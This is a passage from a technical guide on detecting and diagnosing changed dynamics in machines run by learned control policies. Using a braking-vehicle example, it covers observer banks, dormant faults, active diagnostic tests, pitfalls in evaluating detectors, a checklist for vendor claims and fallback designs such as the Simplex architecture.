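Wheel slip complicates the table. A wheel sensor measures how fast the wheel turns, which differs from the vehicle's speed when the tyre slips. If the wheels lock on a wet road, the sensor reads zero while the vehicle keeps sliding. All of r₁, r₂ and r₃ can then shift, although the sensor is working correctly and only the road has changed. Engineers would need to add wheel lock to the table as a separate cause, or use a speed measurement that doesn't depend on the wheels.

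### Banks of observers

An observer is a program that keeps a running estimate of the machine's state. At each step it predicts the next reading, compares it with the actual one and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference. In a bank of observers, each assumes a different fault, and the engineer looks for the one whose predictions keep matching the readings.

The vehicle's bank could contain one observer for a healthy vehicle, one for half braking and one for a speed sensor that reads half the true speed. If the vehicle brakes fully on a wet road at 12 m/s, the healthy observer predicts too large a drop in speed. The halved-sensor observer converts the reading of 12 m/s to a true speed of 24 m/s and predicts that the radar distance will shrink by 2.37 m in one step, but it shrinks by 1.185 m. Only the half-braking observer's predictions match both sensors.

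*Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) applies this idea to actuators in linear systems. It assumes that at most one actuator has lost effectiveness, so a machine with n actuators has n + 1 possible modes, each with its own observer. Readings that break an observer's consistency condition show that a fault has occurred, but readings that satisfy it are inconclusive. The method chooses the observers' correction factors and the machine's input together to make faults easier to diagnose.

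Assuming only one fault at a time keeps the bank small. Ten components need 11 observers, and allowing any two to fail together adds another 45. A fault outside the list is harder to handle, because the bank may match it to whichever listed fault fits best.

### Changes that leave no trace

Parity equations and observer banks need the machine to use the faulty part. A vehicle that cruises on a flat road never brakes, so its trajectory contains no information about worn brakes.

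Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, give an exact condition for such a dormant change. Let π be the deployed policy. A change in mechanism i is dormant under π if

P^π(trajectory up to T | nothing has changed) = P^π(trajectory up to T | mechanism i has changed)

for every time T from the onset until the agent learns its next task. A sufficient condition is that the policy never visits a combination of state and action where the two transition models differ.

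Therefore, no passive detector can detect such a change, whatever it computes and however much data it receives. Its alarm depends only on the trajectory, whose distribution is the same with and without the change, so its alarm probability is also the same. A detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm has a 1% chance of a correct one, and its AUROC is 0.5. For CUSUM, the evidence per step, D, is zero, so the expected delay h/D is unbounded.

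A sensor that measures the mechanism directly would reveal a dormant change. For example, a brake-pad thickness gauge gives different readings for worn and healthy pads even when the vehicle never brakes. Whether a change is dormant therefore depends on which readings the monitor receives.

Many cases are only nearly dormant. If the vehicle brakes hard in one step out of 100,000, only those steps provide evidence about full braking, and the first useful one may come in an emergency. Freezing the policy can make this worse, because a deployed policy often takes only the best action it knows, while agents in training usually also take some random actions, which exercise every part of the machine.

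### Finding the missing experiment

An agent can visit every state and still miss a dormant change. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) shows this with a small maze in which the agent receives a left or right cue at the start. One model keeps the cue in memory and the other doesn't, and their predictions differ only if the agent runs down the corridor. An agent that always waits reaches both memory states, each with probability 1/2, but learns nothing about which model is correct.

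Their proof applies Bayes' rule to two models that give the same probability to every history the policy can generate. The rule multiplies the odds between the models by the ratio of those probabilities, which is always 1, so the odds never change, however large the sample.

A sensible precaution can prevent an agent from collecting the data that would show whether the precaution is needed. In Murjani and Patel's example, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it, in case lateness carries over to the next period. The records can then never show whether it does. Similarly, a vehicle that brakes gently for the rest of the day after one slippery stop cannot detect that the road has dried.

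The PEC algorithm takes two candidate models and a policy, and searches for a reachable situation where the models predict different results for an available action. If the policy never takes such an action there, its data can't distinguish the models. When the search also includes actions the policy avoids, it returns an experiment that would distinguish them. For the vehicle, that experiment is simply to brake hard. If the brakes fade only on the third hard stop in a row, the test is less obvious because it has to be a particular sequence of actions.

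Murjani and Patel tested PEC on 3,700 pairs of models, and it agreed with a brute-force check on all of them. It handled about a million pairs of states in under five seconds. PEC works only with finite models, and an engineer must supply the two candidate models. If these are estimated from data, PEC also needs a tolerance, since two estimates of the same probability almost never match exactly.

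### Testing for a hidden fault before the next task

*Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) distinguishes passive diagnosis, which uses measurements from routine operation, from active diagnosis, which adds an input solely to find faults. Nguyen and Huynh turn active diagnosis into a full procedure for learned policies, called Evidence-Gated Matched-Pulse Transport (EG-MPT). Their agent works on one task while another part of the machine may have weakened. It gets a few tests before it learns its next task, then must decide whether it can do that task safely.

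In the model, each mechanism i has an effectiveness g_i, and at most one mechanism has changed. An effectiveness of 1 is healthy, and 0.5 means that the mechanism delivers half of each command.

1. **Run a diagnostic trajectory.** The engineer prepares a library of short tests, each aimed at one mechanism. A simulator predicts the response of a healthy machine and of a machine with a known fault of effectiveness g_cal. The difference between those predictions is the fault's signature, h. The difference between the actual response and the healthy prediction is r.

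2. **Compute the matched-response score.** The score is S = (r·h)/‖h‖, where r·h multiplies the two sequences entry by entry and adds the products, and ‖h‖ is the length of the signature. Suppose the vehicle brakes fully for three steps and g_cal is 0.5. The signature in the speed readings is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 m/s. If the actual readings exceed the healthy prediction by 0.25, 0.70 and 0.80, then r·h is 1.215, ‖h‖ is 1.12 and S is about 1.08. Errors that don't resemble the signature largely cancel, and unusually strong brakes would give a negative score.

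3. **Update the probability of each location.** The method sorts the score into one of five bins. Earlier calibration runs give the probability of each bin for each possible fault, and Bayes' rule then updates the location probabilities. Suppose the highest bin occurs in 60% of runs with a brake fault and 2% of other runs. A result in that bin raises a 10% probability of a brake fault to 77%. The method chooses the next test by how much it should reduce the expected loss, weighted by the importance of future tasks, per unit of testing cost.

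4. **Estimate the severity.** The bins discard detail, so the method also keeps the size of the response relative to the signature, here 1.215/1.26 = 0.96. A value of 0 corresponds to a healthy mechanism and 1 to the calibrated fault, so 0.96 suggests an effectiveness of about 0.52. The method uses this value only if the observed bin is more likely under a fault in the tested mechanism than under no fault. The severity estimate never influences the location probabilities, so a bad severity model can't cause the method to blame the wrong part.

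5. **Collect recovery data and correct the commands.** After an alarm, the agent may run a few more tests, which refine both the location and the severity. It then multiplies each command by E[G]/E[G²], where G is the uncertain effectiveness. If 0.4 and 0.6 are equally likely, the factor is 1.92, slightly less than the 2 that a certain effectiveness of 0.5 would justify.

6. **Bound the return and decide.** For each possible task, the method simulates the corrected policy under all the remaining possibilities and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the return. The lower bound is L = μ − σ·√((1−α)/α). With an allowed error rate α of 10%, this is μ − 3σ. The formula holds for a distribution of any shape, provided that the mean and standard deviation are right. If L is at least the required return, the agent deploys the corrected policy. Otherwise it abstains and uses a fallback.

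If the required return is 0.85 and the predicted mean is 0.95, a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.89, so the agent deploys. A standard deviation of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.80, so it abstains.

The correction can't help the braking vehicle, because its policy already sends the maximum command and the brakes can't deliver twice the maximum. Nguyen and Huynh found the same limit in a simulated power grid, where compensating for a severe fault often required a generator to change its output faster than it physically could. They conclude that the return bound has to account for actuator limits. For the vehicle, only the method's decision to abstain is useful.

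### What the simulations found

The main experiments use six simulated robots. In 80% of trials, one unused actuator drops to 35% of its strength. The robot's next task is to follow a movement that uses one particular actuator. The agent can run one test every five rounds between the fault and the new task, and the alarm rule is designed for a 5% false-alarm rate in healthy trials. For each column, the table compares EG-MPT with the best of seven other ways of choosing tests. A return of 1 means perfect tracking.

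| Robot | Actuators that could fail | Faults detected, EG-MPT | Faults detected, best other | Return, EG-MPT | Return, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Hopper | 2 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 0.994 | 0.892 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 75.0% | 33.5% | 0.987 | 0.969 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 73.5% | 77.0% | 0.991 | 0.960 |
| Ant | 7 | 55.5% | 32.5% | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5% | 24.0% | 0.992 | 0.993 |

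Detection gets harder when there are more possible faults, because the agent has time for only about three to seven tests after the fault. In a separate experiment on four robots, EG-MPT found 20% of faults with two tests, 48% with four and 69% with six.

Much of this difficulty doesn't show up in the average return. On Humanoid, one of the other methods detected no faults and still had a return of about 0.99. Each of the 16 tasks is equally likely and uses one actuator, so a single fault affects roughly one task in 16, and even complete failure on that task would lower the average by only about 6%. An engineer who cares about the one task that needs the brakes should look at that task's return separately.

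The return bound failed more often than its nominal 10% error rate. Results fell below the bound 15% of the time on four of the robots, and 27% of the time on two walking simulations with fault severities absent from calibration. The method had already abstained in 64% of those walking tests. The other methods often had higher violation rates with the same bound, so the problem is mostly in the simulated return distribution. The formula assumes that this distribution is calibrated, and Nguyen and Huynh found that the response to a fault saturated when the fault was severe and was too small to distinguish from noise when it was mild.

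In a driving simulation where the throttle was in use and the brakes and steering were dormant, EG-MPT left more time before a potential collision than most other methods, but only tied for the best collision rate. It clearly failed in an inventory simulation where suppliers delivered less than the company ordered, wrongly declaring contracts ready in 4% to 8% of cases, compared with about 1% or fewer for the best alternative. Delays and stock levels separated the fault from its effect, so the response to a short test was a poor guide to later service.

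All of this evidence comes from simulation. The robots ran each test from a saved starting state, which can't be restored for a vehicle on a road. The method also needs labelled calibration runs with each type of fault, and it doesn't model two faults at once.

The method can also mistake a sensor fault for a weak actuator. If the vehicle's test records only speed, a sensor that reads half the true speed looks the same as half-strength brakes, and the method would report with high confidence that the brakes had failed. Adding the radar distance to the measured response would help, but the engineer should also include the sensor fault as a separate hypothesis.

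### How long a brake test takes

Full braking on the wet road shifts the residual by two standard deviations at each step, so after n steps the expected sums of the residuals on the two roads differ by 2√n standard deviations. Limiting the chance of mistaking either road for the other to 1% requires a difference of about 4.65 standard deviations, which takes six steps, or 0.6 seconds. A test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough would take about three steps on average.

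The test is useful only if it begins early enough for the vehicle to stop afterwards. On a wet road, a vehicle that begins the test 15 m from the obstacle is 8.3 m away after six steps, travelling at 10.2 m/s, and needs 17.3 m to stop. If it begins 30 m away, it has 23.3 m left and can stop with 6 m to spare. On a dry road, the same test slows the vehicle from 12 to 8.4 m/s, after which it can accelerate again.

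A short, hard braking test is better than a long, gentle one. Braking at 3 m/s² or less cannot detect this wet road, because the tyres can still provide that deceleration in full. At 4 m/s², the speed lost per step differs by 0.1 m/s between the two roads, and reaching a 1% error rate takes 49 steps. The vehicle would stop before the test ended.

A small loss of grip takes more than one stop to confirm, as it does with CUSUM. At a 20% loss, the test needs 34 steps of full braking, so the monitor has to combine data from several stops.

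### When a test is too costly or unsafe

Hard braking is uncomfortable for passengers, wears the brakes and endangers traffic behind. If a following driver takes one second to react, the gap shrinks by about 2.5 m during a dry-road test and the pause after it. The vehicle should test only when its rear sensors show enough room. In a bend, hard braking can use up the grip that the tyres need for steering, and this risk is highest on the slippery roads that the test is meant to detect.

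False alarms also add up. With a 1% error rate, a vehicle that runs ten tests a day on dry roads raises a false alarm every ten days on average, and a fleet of 1,000 raises 100 a day. If one test in a hundred takes place on a wet road, about half of the alarms are false. A second test can resolve most of them, but it requires more hard braking.

Mechanisms that can change quickly need more frequent tests. Brake pads wear over weeks, so one test a day in an empty depot is enough. The test needs little space, since six steps of full braking from 5 m/s on a dry floor take less than 2 m. It gives no information about grip on the road outside, which can change within a few metres. A rain sensor or a weather report can indicate when another test is worthwhile.

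Testing the brakes is usually safe because it slows the vehicle, but a drone that cuts one motor to check the other three may fall, and a robot arm that relaxes its grip to test it may drop the load. An engineer can run such tests on the ground or with an empty gripper, though the results may not hold under full load. Some parts, such as airbags and single-use parachutes, can't be reused after a full test, so the alternatives are a sensor on the part, tests on samples from the same batch, and replacement on a fixed schedule.

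## Testing a detector before relying on it

A detector needs to be tested on the machine it will monitor. Engineers change the dynamics on purpose, run the machine, and record whether the detector raises an alarm and how soon. Published results can't replace this test because they come from other machines, policies and faults, but they do show how easily a test can make a detector look better than it is.

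### The procedure

1. Choose the changes and their severities from the tolerated range. The braking vehicle can lose 20% of its grip before it hits the obstacle, so useful settings are losses of 10%, 20%, 25% and 50%. An alarm at 10% counts as false, and silence at 25% counts as a miss. The list should also include harmless conditions that could set off the alarm, such as a gentle slope or a full load of passengers.
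2. Set the threshold on normal runs that play no other part in the test, and leave it alone afterwards.
3. Inject each change at a known step, and vary that step between runs. If the road turns wet while the vehicle cruises, the change stays dormant until the vehicle brakes hard. The log should therefore contain both the onset and the first step at which the change affects the motion.
4. Run the frozen policy live under the fault. On a test track, a wet skid pad gives a real loss of grip. A small program that passes only half of each command to the brakes imitates a worn servo. The log should keep the command that the policy issued, since the monitor will receive that command in service.
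5. Repeat each run without the fault. In a simulator, the same random seed reproduces the same start, bumps and sensor noise. On a track, the same entry speed and braking point come closest.
6. Compare the faulty and clean runs at the same time steps. Count the alarms that came early enough to act on, the misses, and the alarms in the clean runs.

The number of runs limits how high a detection rate a test can establish. If a monitor detects a change in all of 20 runs, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86% (at 95% confidence). Showing a rate of at least 99% takes about 300 runs without a miss, for each type and severity of change. That many runs is practical only in a simulator, so track tests usually serve to check the simulator at a few settings.

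### Why editing a recording is not enough

Altering the numbers in a recorded normal run takes less work than running the agent with a fault. But for a fault in the actuators or the dynamics, it produces the wrong data, because the policy never reacts to the fault.

Suppose the recording contains a gentle stop in which the policy commands half braking and the vehicle loses 0.3 m/s per step. To imitate a servo that delivers half the pressure, an engineer edits the recording so that the vehicle loses 0.15 m/s per step. The dynamics model predicts a loss of 0.3 m/s, so the residual is 0.15 m/s. On a real vehicle with this fault, the policy would respond to the excess speed by braking harder. At full braking, the vehicle would lose 0.3 m/s per step where the model predicts 0.6 m/s, so the residual would be 0.3 m/s, twice the residual in the edited recording.

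For a monitor that reads only speeds, however, testing on the edited recording overstates performance. Speed in that recording falls unusually slowly, which is easy to detect. On the real vehicle, it falls by the usual 0.3 m/s per step, so the monitor would miss the change.

Altering the commands in a recording doesn't reproduce an actuator or dynamics fault, because the next recorded state still follows from the command that the machine carried out. Mittag and colleagues therefore apply these faults while the policy is running, and edit recordings only for five faults that affect the observations.

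Even for sensor faults, editing the log omits the policy's response to false readings. Danesh and Fern corrupted the readings before the policy received them, so their sensor faults also changed how the machine moved. In *OOD-RL-Bench* the edited readings never reach the policy, so its sensor results apply to faults in the log rather than in the control loop.

### Comparing the same moment in two runs

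Most benchmarks start the fault partway through a run and compare the scores before the onset with those after it. This comparison is misleading if the score drifts during a normal run. For example, a detector that outputs the step number as its score gets an AUROC of 1, because every score after the onset is higher than every score before it, even though the score contains no information about the machine. Comparing the faulty run with a clean run over the same steps gives the correct AUROC of 0.5.

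Mittag and colleagues measured how detector scores drift without any change in the environment by assigning a made-up change time to clean runs and computing AUROC as if the change were real. One of their eight detectors, which estimates Lyapunov divergence (the rate at which neighbouring trajectories move apart), had an AUROC of 0.812 only because its score rises with time. Five others, including the probabilistic ensemble of Haider and colleagues, had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. A density estimate had 0.376 because its score tends to fall during a run, so a before-and-after comparison makes it look worse than it is.

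Comparing the same time steps lowered the Lyapunov detector's average AUROC over all faults from 0.901 to 0.539 and the ensemble's from 0.935 to 0.874.

Mittag and colleagues also compute an adjusted score, the raw AUROC minus the clean-run AUROC plus 0.5, but offer it only as a diagnostic. The adjustment can overcorrect. For example, a detector with a raw AUROC of 1 and a clean-run AUROC of 0.68 would get 0.82, even if it separates faulty from clean runs perfectly.

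The matched comparison also has a weakness, because the faulty and clean runs diverge after the fault begins. 300 steps later, the faulty machine may be in a state the clean one never reaches. A high score at that point reflects where the fault has taken the machine, and an alarm may come too late to help.

### What the metrics leave out

AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but it doesn't account for when the high scores occur. Suppose a run has 334 steps after the onset, and a detector's scores are no better than chance for the first 50 and perfect for the rest. Its AUROC is 0.925, but it would be useless for the braking vehicle, which has only about five steps in which an alarm is useful.

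The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of normal steps that exceed the threshold when the threshold is low enough for 95% of changed steps to exceed it. An engineer can't set a threshold this way in practice, because it requires data from the fault. The rate can also be too pessimistic, because a monitor needs only one timely alarm per fault. For full braking on the wet road, the rate is 36%, but CUSUM, applied to the same residuals, detects the wet road in about six steps and averages at least 100,000 steps between false alarms.

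Detection delay is a more relevant measure, but it depends heavily on how the tester counts missed faults. Liu and colleagues count a miss as the longest possible delay. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which proposes a monitor for robot policies, averages only over the failures that the monitor detected. Suppose one detector catches a fault 5 steps after onset in two runs out of ten and misses it in the other eight, while a second catches it after 20 steps in all ten. Leaving out the misses gives average delays of 5 and 20 steps, so the first detector looks four times faster. Counting each miss as 100 steps gives averages of 81 and 20.

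A detector may also have a short delay because it raises frequent false alarms. An alarm that goes off at random on 20% of steps will, on average, go off about 5 steps after any change. One of Danesh and Fern's simpler detectors, a random forest, raised false alarms on 20% of normal steps in CartPole and took 8.9 steps on average to detect a dynamics change. Their main detector, with 16% false alarms, took 3.6 steps. Random alarms at that rate would take about 6, so the detector beat chance, but by much less than its short delay suggests. A more useful measure is the share of faulty runs in which the alarm came while there was still time to act, at a stated false-alarm rate.

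Few papers report false alarms per hour of operation, the figure that matters most to an operator. Many give a rate per run instead. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a learned safety certificate, a function of the state that should not rise on average while the system behaves as expected. The guarantee limits the chance of a false alarm within one episode, however long the monitor watches it, and the monitor resets its evidence for the next episode. With a limit of 5% and 60 episodes an hour, the guarantee allows an average of up to three false alarms an hour.

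The count also depends on what one treats as a single alarm. *DQE* (2026), which proposes a new metric, notes that many existing metrics give the same score to one long false alarm and to several scattered ones of the same total length, even though the scattered ones would trigger more interventions. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) considers a stricter case where the operator switches the system off after the first false alarm and so misses every later fault. The popular F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of changed steps that the detector flags), hardly reflects the effect of that first false alarm.

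A detector's precision in a test may not hold in deployment, because it depends on how common changed steps are. A detector that flags 95% of changed steps and 1% of normal ones has a precision of 99% in a test where half the steps are changed. If one step in 10,000 is changed, its precision is about 1%.

Combining several of these figures into one doesn't solve the problem. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) compared more than twenty metrics and found that they differ by up to a factor of ten in how well they separate real detectors from random guessing. A quick check is to run random scores through the same evaluation and see how well they do.

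### Eight detectors on a simulated moon lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* is the most careful of the published comparisons, although its results cover only one task, LunarLander. The agent lands a craft by firing its main engine, firing a side engine or doing nothing. The state has eight variables: position, velocity, tilt, spin and whether each leg touches the ground. The policy, a variant of DQN, had already solved the task and stayed frozen throughout. Mittag and colleagues fitted the detectors on 30 normal runs and tested them on 20 runs for each of nine faults. Each run lasted up to 500 steps and the fault began at step 166, so the longest possible detection delay was 334 steps.

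The table gives each detector's average over the nine faults. The false-positive rates are measured at 95% detection, where an uninformative detector's rate would be about 0.95.

| Detector | What its score measures | AUROC | False-positive rate | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic ensemble | Smallest error among sampled predictions of the next state | 0.874 | 0.378 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Unusual statistics in a window of recent data | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49 |
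| Kernel density | Rarity of the data in training | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Variance among several models' predictions | 0.720 | 0.642 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the data from a compressed form | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the training average, scaled by the usual spread | 0.649 | 0.743 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate | 0.539 | 0.742 | 262 |
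| CUSUM | Accumulated excess of one statistic over its normal mean | 0.495 | 0.806 | 146 |

The probabilistic ensemble has the best AUROC but the longest detection delay. It ranks faulty steps above clean ones quite well, but its scores rarely reach the alarm threshold, which is set to the largest error on held-out normal data. A few large errors in normal flight are enough to raise that threshold above most of the scores on faulty steps.

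Haider and colleagues ran into this problem when they set the threshold at the largest normal error. On their HalfCheetah task, this gave an F1 score of 0.60, while a threshold at the average normal error gave 0.83. On CartPole the largest error did better, scoring 0.92 against 0.62 for the average. They attributed the difference to HalfCheetah's longer episodes, which supplied more normal data and therefore more extreme errors. A threshold at the maximum keeps rising as the engineer collects more normal data, so extra calibration makes the monitor slower to detect a change. A threshold at a fixed percentile avoids this problem.

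The second table lists the faults. The best detector is the one with the highest AUROC, and the last column gives the shortest average delay among the eight.

| Fault | How applied | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Its delay | Shortest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Edited | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings drop to zero | Edited | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
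| Readings shuffled in time | Edited | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden jump in level and spread | Edited | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| Readings arrive late | Edited | Probabilistic ensemble | 0.697 | 0.846 | 323 | 73 |
| Stuck actuator | Live | Kernel density | 0.919 | 0.509 | 45 | 32 |
| Every movement scaled up | Live | Probabilistic ensemble | 0.927 | 0.170 | 297 | 27 |
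| Movement scaled only when the main engine fires | Live | Probabilistic ensemble | 0.636 | 0.876 | 334 | 146 |
| Scaling that grows over 200 steps | Live | Probabilistic ensemble | 0.869 | 0.487 | 326 | 81 |

Four of the five edited faults are almost perfectly detectable, which raises the averages. On the three changes to the dynamics, the ensemble averages 0.81, compared with 0.874 overall. The first five rows are not relevant to choosing a monitor for changed dynamics.

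The ensemble's delay for the action-specific fault is 334 steps, so it gave no useful alarm in any of the 20 runs. The labels may also contribute to the low AUROC of 0.636. The benchmark counts every step after the onset as changed, but the fault acts only when the main engine fires. If the engine fires on 30% of steps, a detector that flags exactly those steps would have an AUROC of only 0.65. Scoring only the steps on which the fault acts would show how much of the low AUROC is due to the detector rather than the labels.

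The kernel density estimate did best on the stuck actuator, but Mittag and colleagues caution against concluding that it identifies actuator faults. With a stuck actuator, the lander soon drifts into unusual states, and the estimate responds to those states.

The published delay tables give no false-alarm rates for the thresholds used, so a short delay could come from frequent false alarms. This matters for the detector based on time-series features, which has nearly the best AUROC and by far the shortest average delay, making it look like the practical choice. For late readings, its AUROC was 0.533, close to chance, yet it raised an alarm after 73 steps on average. It probably raises alarms about that often on clean runs too, which would be one about every seven seconds at the braking vehicle's ten steps per second.

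CUSUM did worst, although Mittag and colleagues expected it to do best on sustained changes. A lander's descent has distinct phases, so CUSUM's running sum probably accumulates the ordinary differences between them.

Mittag and colleagues also tested the ensemble detector on different severities of one fault, which scales every movement. The AUROC was 0.608 when movements were 1.15 times their normal size, 0.714 at 1.3 times, 0.826 at 1.6, 0.882 at 1.9 and 0.927 at 2.2. The false-positive rate fell from 0.695 to 0.170 over the same range. The 0.927 in the table is therefore for a lander that moves more than twice as far per step as it should. The sweep doesn't include how often the lander still landed safely, so we can't tell from it which of these severities need an alarm.

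### Earlier benchmarks

*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) changes gravity, masses, lengths and forces in CartPole and Pendulum, mostly to between a tenth and ten times their normal values, and corrupts the images in the video game Pong. Each change lasts for a whole episode rather than starting partway through, so the benchmark can't measure detection delay. It also includes only changes that made the trained policy fail, so it can't test whether a detector raises an alarm when a change is harmless.

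One paper's main tables report the best of five trials, which overstates the performance a user would get. With gravity at eight times its normal value, one detector's best AUROC was 0.992, but its five trials averaged 0.824 and the worst was 0.693.

Danesh and Fern introduced changes at random steps and measured delay and false alarms as well as AUROC. They avoided faults that made the policy fall or crash at once, reasoning that such failures are trivial to detect and that a detector should give warning before a disaster. Their benchmark has 10,000 normal runs for each of seven environments and 1,000 for each fault, but the runs do not include the commands. Some faults are also very small. For the four simulated robots, the changed gravity lies between 9.8, the normal value, and 10.5, so some runs counted as changed have almost normal gravity, and no detector could do well on them.

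Two later papers, by Haider and colleagues and by Nasvytis and colleagues, describe this benchmark's faults as observation noise, although half of the faults change the dynamics. Haider and colleagues ran their own detector only on the four sensor faults and could not reproduce Danesh and Fern's published results.

Haider and colleagues report the policy's reward alongside the detector's AUROC for the scenarios they added in 2023, so readers can see whether a change affected the policy's performance. The scenarios leave out intermediate severities and changes that drastically alter the dynamics without affecting the reward.

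Nasvytis and colleagues objected in 2024 that existing benchmarks used faults with no structure in time, whereas a fault such as a smudge on a camera lens causes the same error in one reading after another. Their correlated-noise tests fill that gap. Aljaafari and colleagues' 2025 test of DEEDEE still uses three simulated tasks and compares steps before the onset with steps after it. Read literally, its description also puts anomalies into the 45 episodes used to train the detectors. That may be a wording error, but it is worth checking, because a detector that learned from faulty data would treat the fault as normal.

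### Limits of the evidence

All of these benchmarks run in simulators, and every one from 2021 to 2025 includes CartPole, a pole-balancing task that poorly represents a machine with worn parts, several sensors and a changing load. The faults are also simpler than real ones, because the tester knows the exact step when the fault begins, only one thing changes, and in most tests the change lasts until the end of the run. On a real vehicle, road grip can drop and recover, and nobody can say exactly when a brake pad became worn.

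Detection counts from real robots are rare. In *RoboMonitor* (2026), a monitor on a reel-packing robot detected 15 of 18 failures in 40 trials and triggered no false recoveries. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 59% to 96%, and up to 7% of trials could produce a false trigger. These were task failures, which can happen with unchanged dynamics, so the result is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect a dynamics shift. The monitor also takes about 0.2 seconds for each judgement, or two of the braking vehicle's steps.

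A test covers only the faults that somebody thought to inject. A monitor that passes a test with ten faults may still miss an eleventh, and repeating the test with the same ten will not show this.

### A checklist for published and vendor claims

1. What does the alarm detect? Changed dynamics, a faulty sensor, an unfamiliar state and a failed task are different events. Cao and colleagues make clear, for example, that their alarm is evidence against a safety certificate and doesn't directly predict an unsafe state.
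2. Did the policy run live under the fault? For actuators and dynamics, results from edited recordings deserve little weight.
3. Do the severities include changes just inside and just outside the policy's tolerated range, and does the report state what happened to the machine at each one?
4. Did the testers compare faulty and clean runs at the same time steps? If not, ask for the AUROC on clean runs with a made-up onset. A value far from 0.5 means that the headline figure is unreliable.
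5. How did they choose the threshold? *DQE* criticises the common practice of choosing, for each detector and each data series, the threshold that gives the best result. A buyer can't do that before the fault has happened.
6. How many separate false alarms occur per hour of normal operation, and over how many hours did the testers count? Supporting a claim of fewer than one in 100 hours takes about 300 hours without any. The 20 clean runs in a benchmark like *OOD-RL-Bench* would amount to 17 minutes at ten steps per second.
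7. Were those hours typical? A count from dry motorways says little about steep hills or emergency stops.
8. Does the delay include missed faults and computing time, and does it come from the same threshold as the false-alarm rate? Ask what share of alarms came in time to act.
9. Are there results for each fault? An average can hide a fault that the monitor never detects.
10. How many runs and training seeds stand behind each number, and is it the mean or the best trial?
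11. How do random alarms at the same rate perform, and how does a simple method such as the distance to the nearest training data?
12. Did the test use the policy, software version and sensors that will be in service? After any retraining, the engineers have to run the test again.

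## What to do after an alarm

Even a monitor that passes every test cannot prevent accidents by itself. After an alarm, the machine or a person has to act, and the action has to be safe even if nobody has measured the current dynamics yet. It should also do little harm when the alarm is false.

### Six possible responses

| Response | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The machine can come to rest in time, and standing still is safe | Aircraft can't stop in the air, and a car that stops in a flooded street blocks traffic |
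| Slow down | The danger grows with speed | The machine needs speed to stay up, or the danger lies ahead at any speed, like deep water |
| Hand over to a person | The person has time, information and few other alarms | The danger is seconds away, or a storm sets off alarms across a fleet |
| Switch to a fallback controller | The fallback copes with the changed dynamics, and the machine can still recover | Its designers assumed the old dynamics, or the switch comes late |
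| Adapt the policy | Training covered similar changes, and the machine has force to spare | The policy already sends the maximum command |
| Retrain | The change lasts, and the machine can practise safely | The change passes before training ends |

On the wet road, the alarm comes about six steps into the emergency stop. By then no response can prevent the collision, because the policy is already braking as hard as it can. But after the alarm, the vehicle can drive more slowly to make the next stop safer. At 8.5 m/s instead of 12 m/s, it needs 12 m to stop on the wet road, the same distance it needed at 12 m/s on the dry road, so it still has 3 m to spare.

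Slowing down has little downside and is easy to undo, so the vehicle can do it on weaker evidence than it would need for a response that strands passengers. With a CUSUM threshold of 5.3 instead of 11.5, the vehicle would react after about three wet steps, with an average of at least ten emergency stops between false alarms. Slowing down isn't always enough, though. The Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down for the flood but still drove into it.

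The right response to an alarm depends on how much time is left to act. A person who needs three seconds to look up and take the controls can't help during a stop that lasts 1.55 seconds. With worn brake pads, there are days to respond, and the best response is to call a mechanic. In cases between these two, the machine has to stay safe until the person takes over, so a handover usually needs a fallback controller as well. Even a person who has time to take over may not be able to recover the machine. An X-15 pilot, for example, reported odd behavior in the controls 75 seconds before the aircraft broke up.

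A wrong diagnosis can make a sensible response useless. Suppose the speed sensor reads half the true speed, but the monitor attributes the alarm to the road. The new limit of 8.5 m/s then has no effect, because the sensor reads 6 m/s when the vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s.

### How the Simplex architecture switches controllers

The best-known design for switching to a fallback controller is the Simplex architecture. Engineers first proposed it for trying out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The learned controller normally runs the system, and a decision module chooses at every step whether the fallback controller should take over. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of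 brakes.

The choice depends on the fallback's recoverable region. This is the set of states from which the fallback can bring the machine back to normal operation without breaking a safety limit on the way. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe a recent version for a wheeled robot that follows a path:

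1. Before deployment, engineers pick a fallback simple enough to analyse and compute its recoverable region from a model of the machine.
2. In operation, the learned controller proposes an action.
3. The decision module predicts the state to which this action would lead.
4. If the predicted state lies in the region, the machine carries out the action.
5. If not, the module discards the action and the fallback takes over. The machine can still recover at this point, because the same check succeeded one step earlier.
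6. The fallback keeps control until the state is well inside the region. The margin stops the two controllers from alternating rapidly at its edge.

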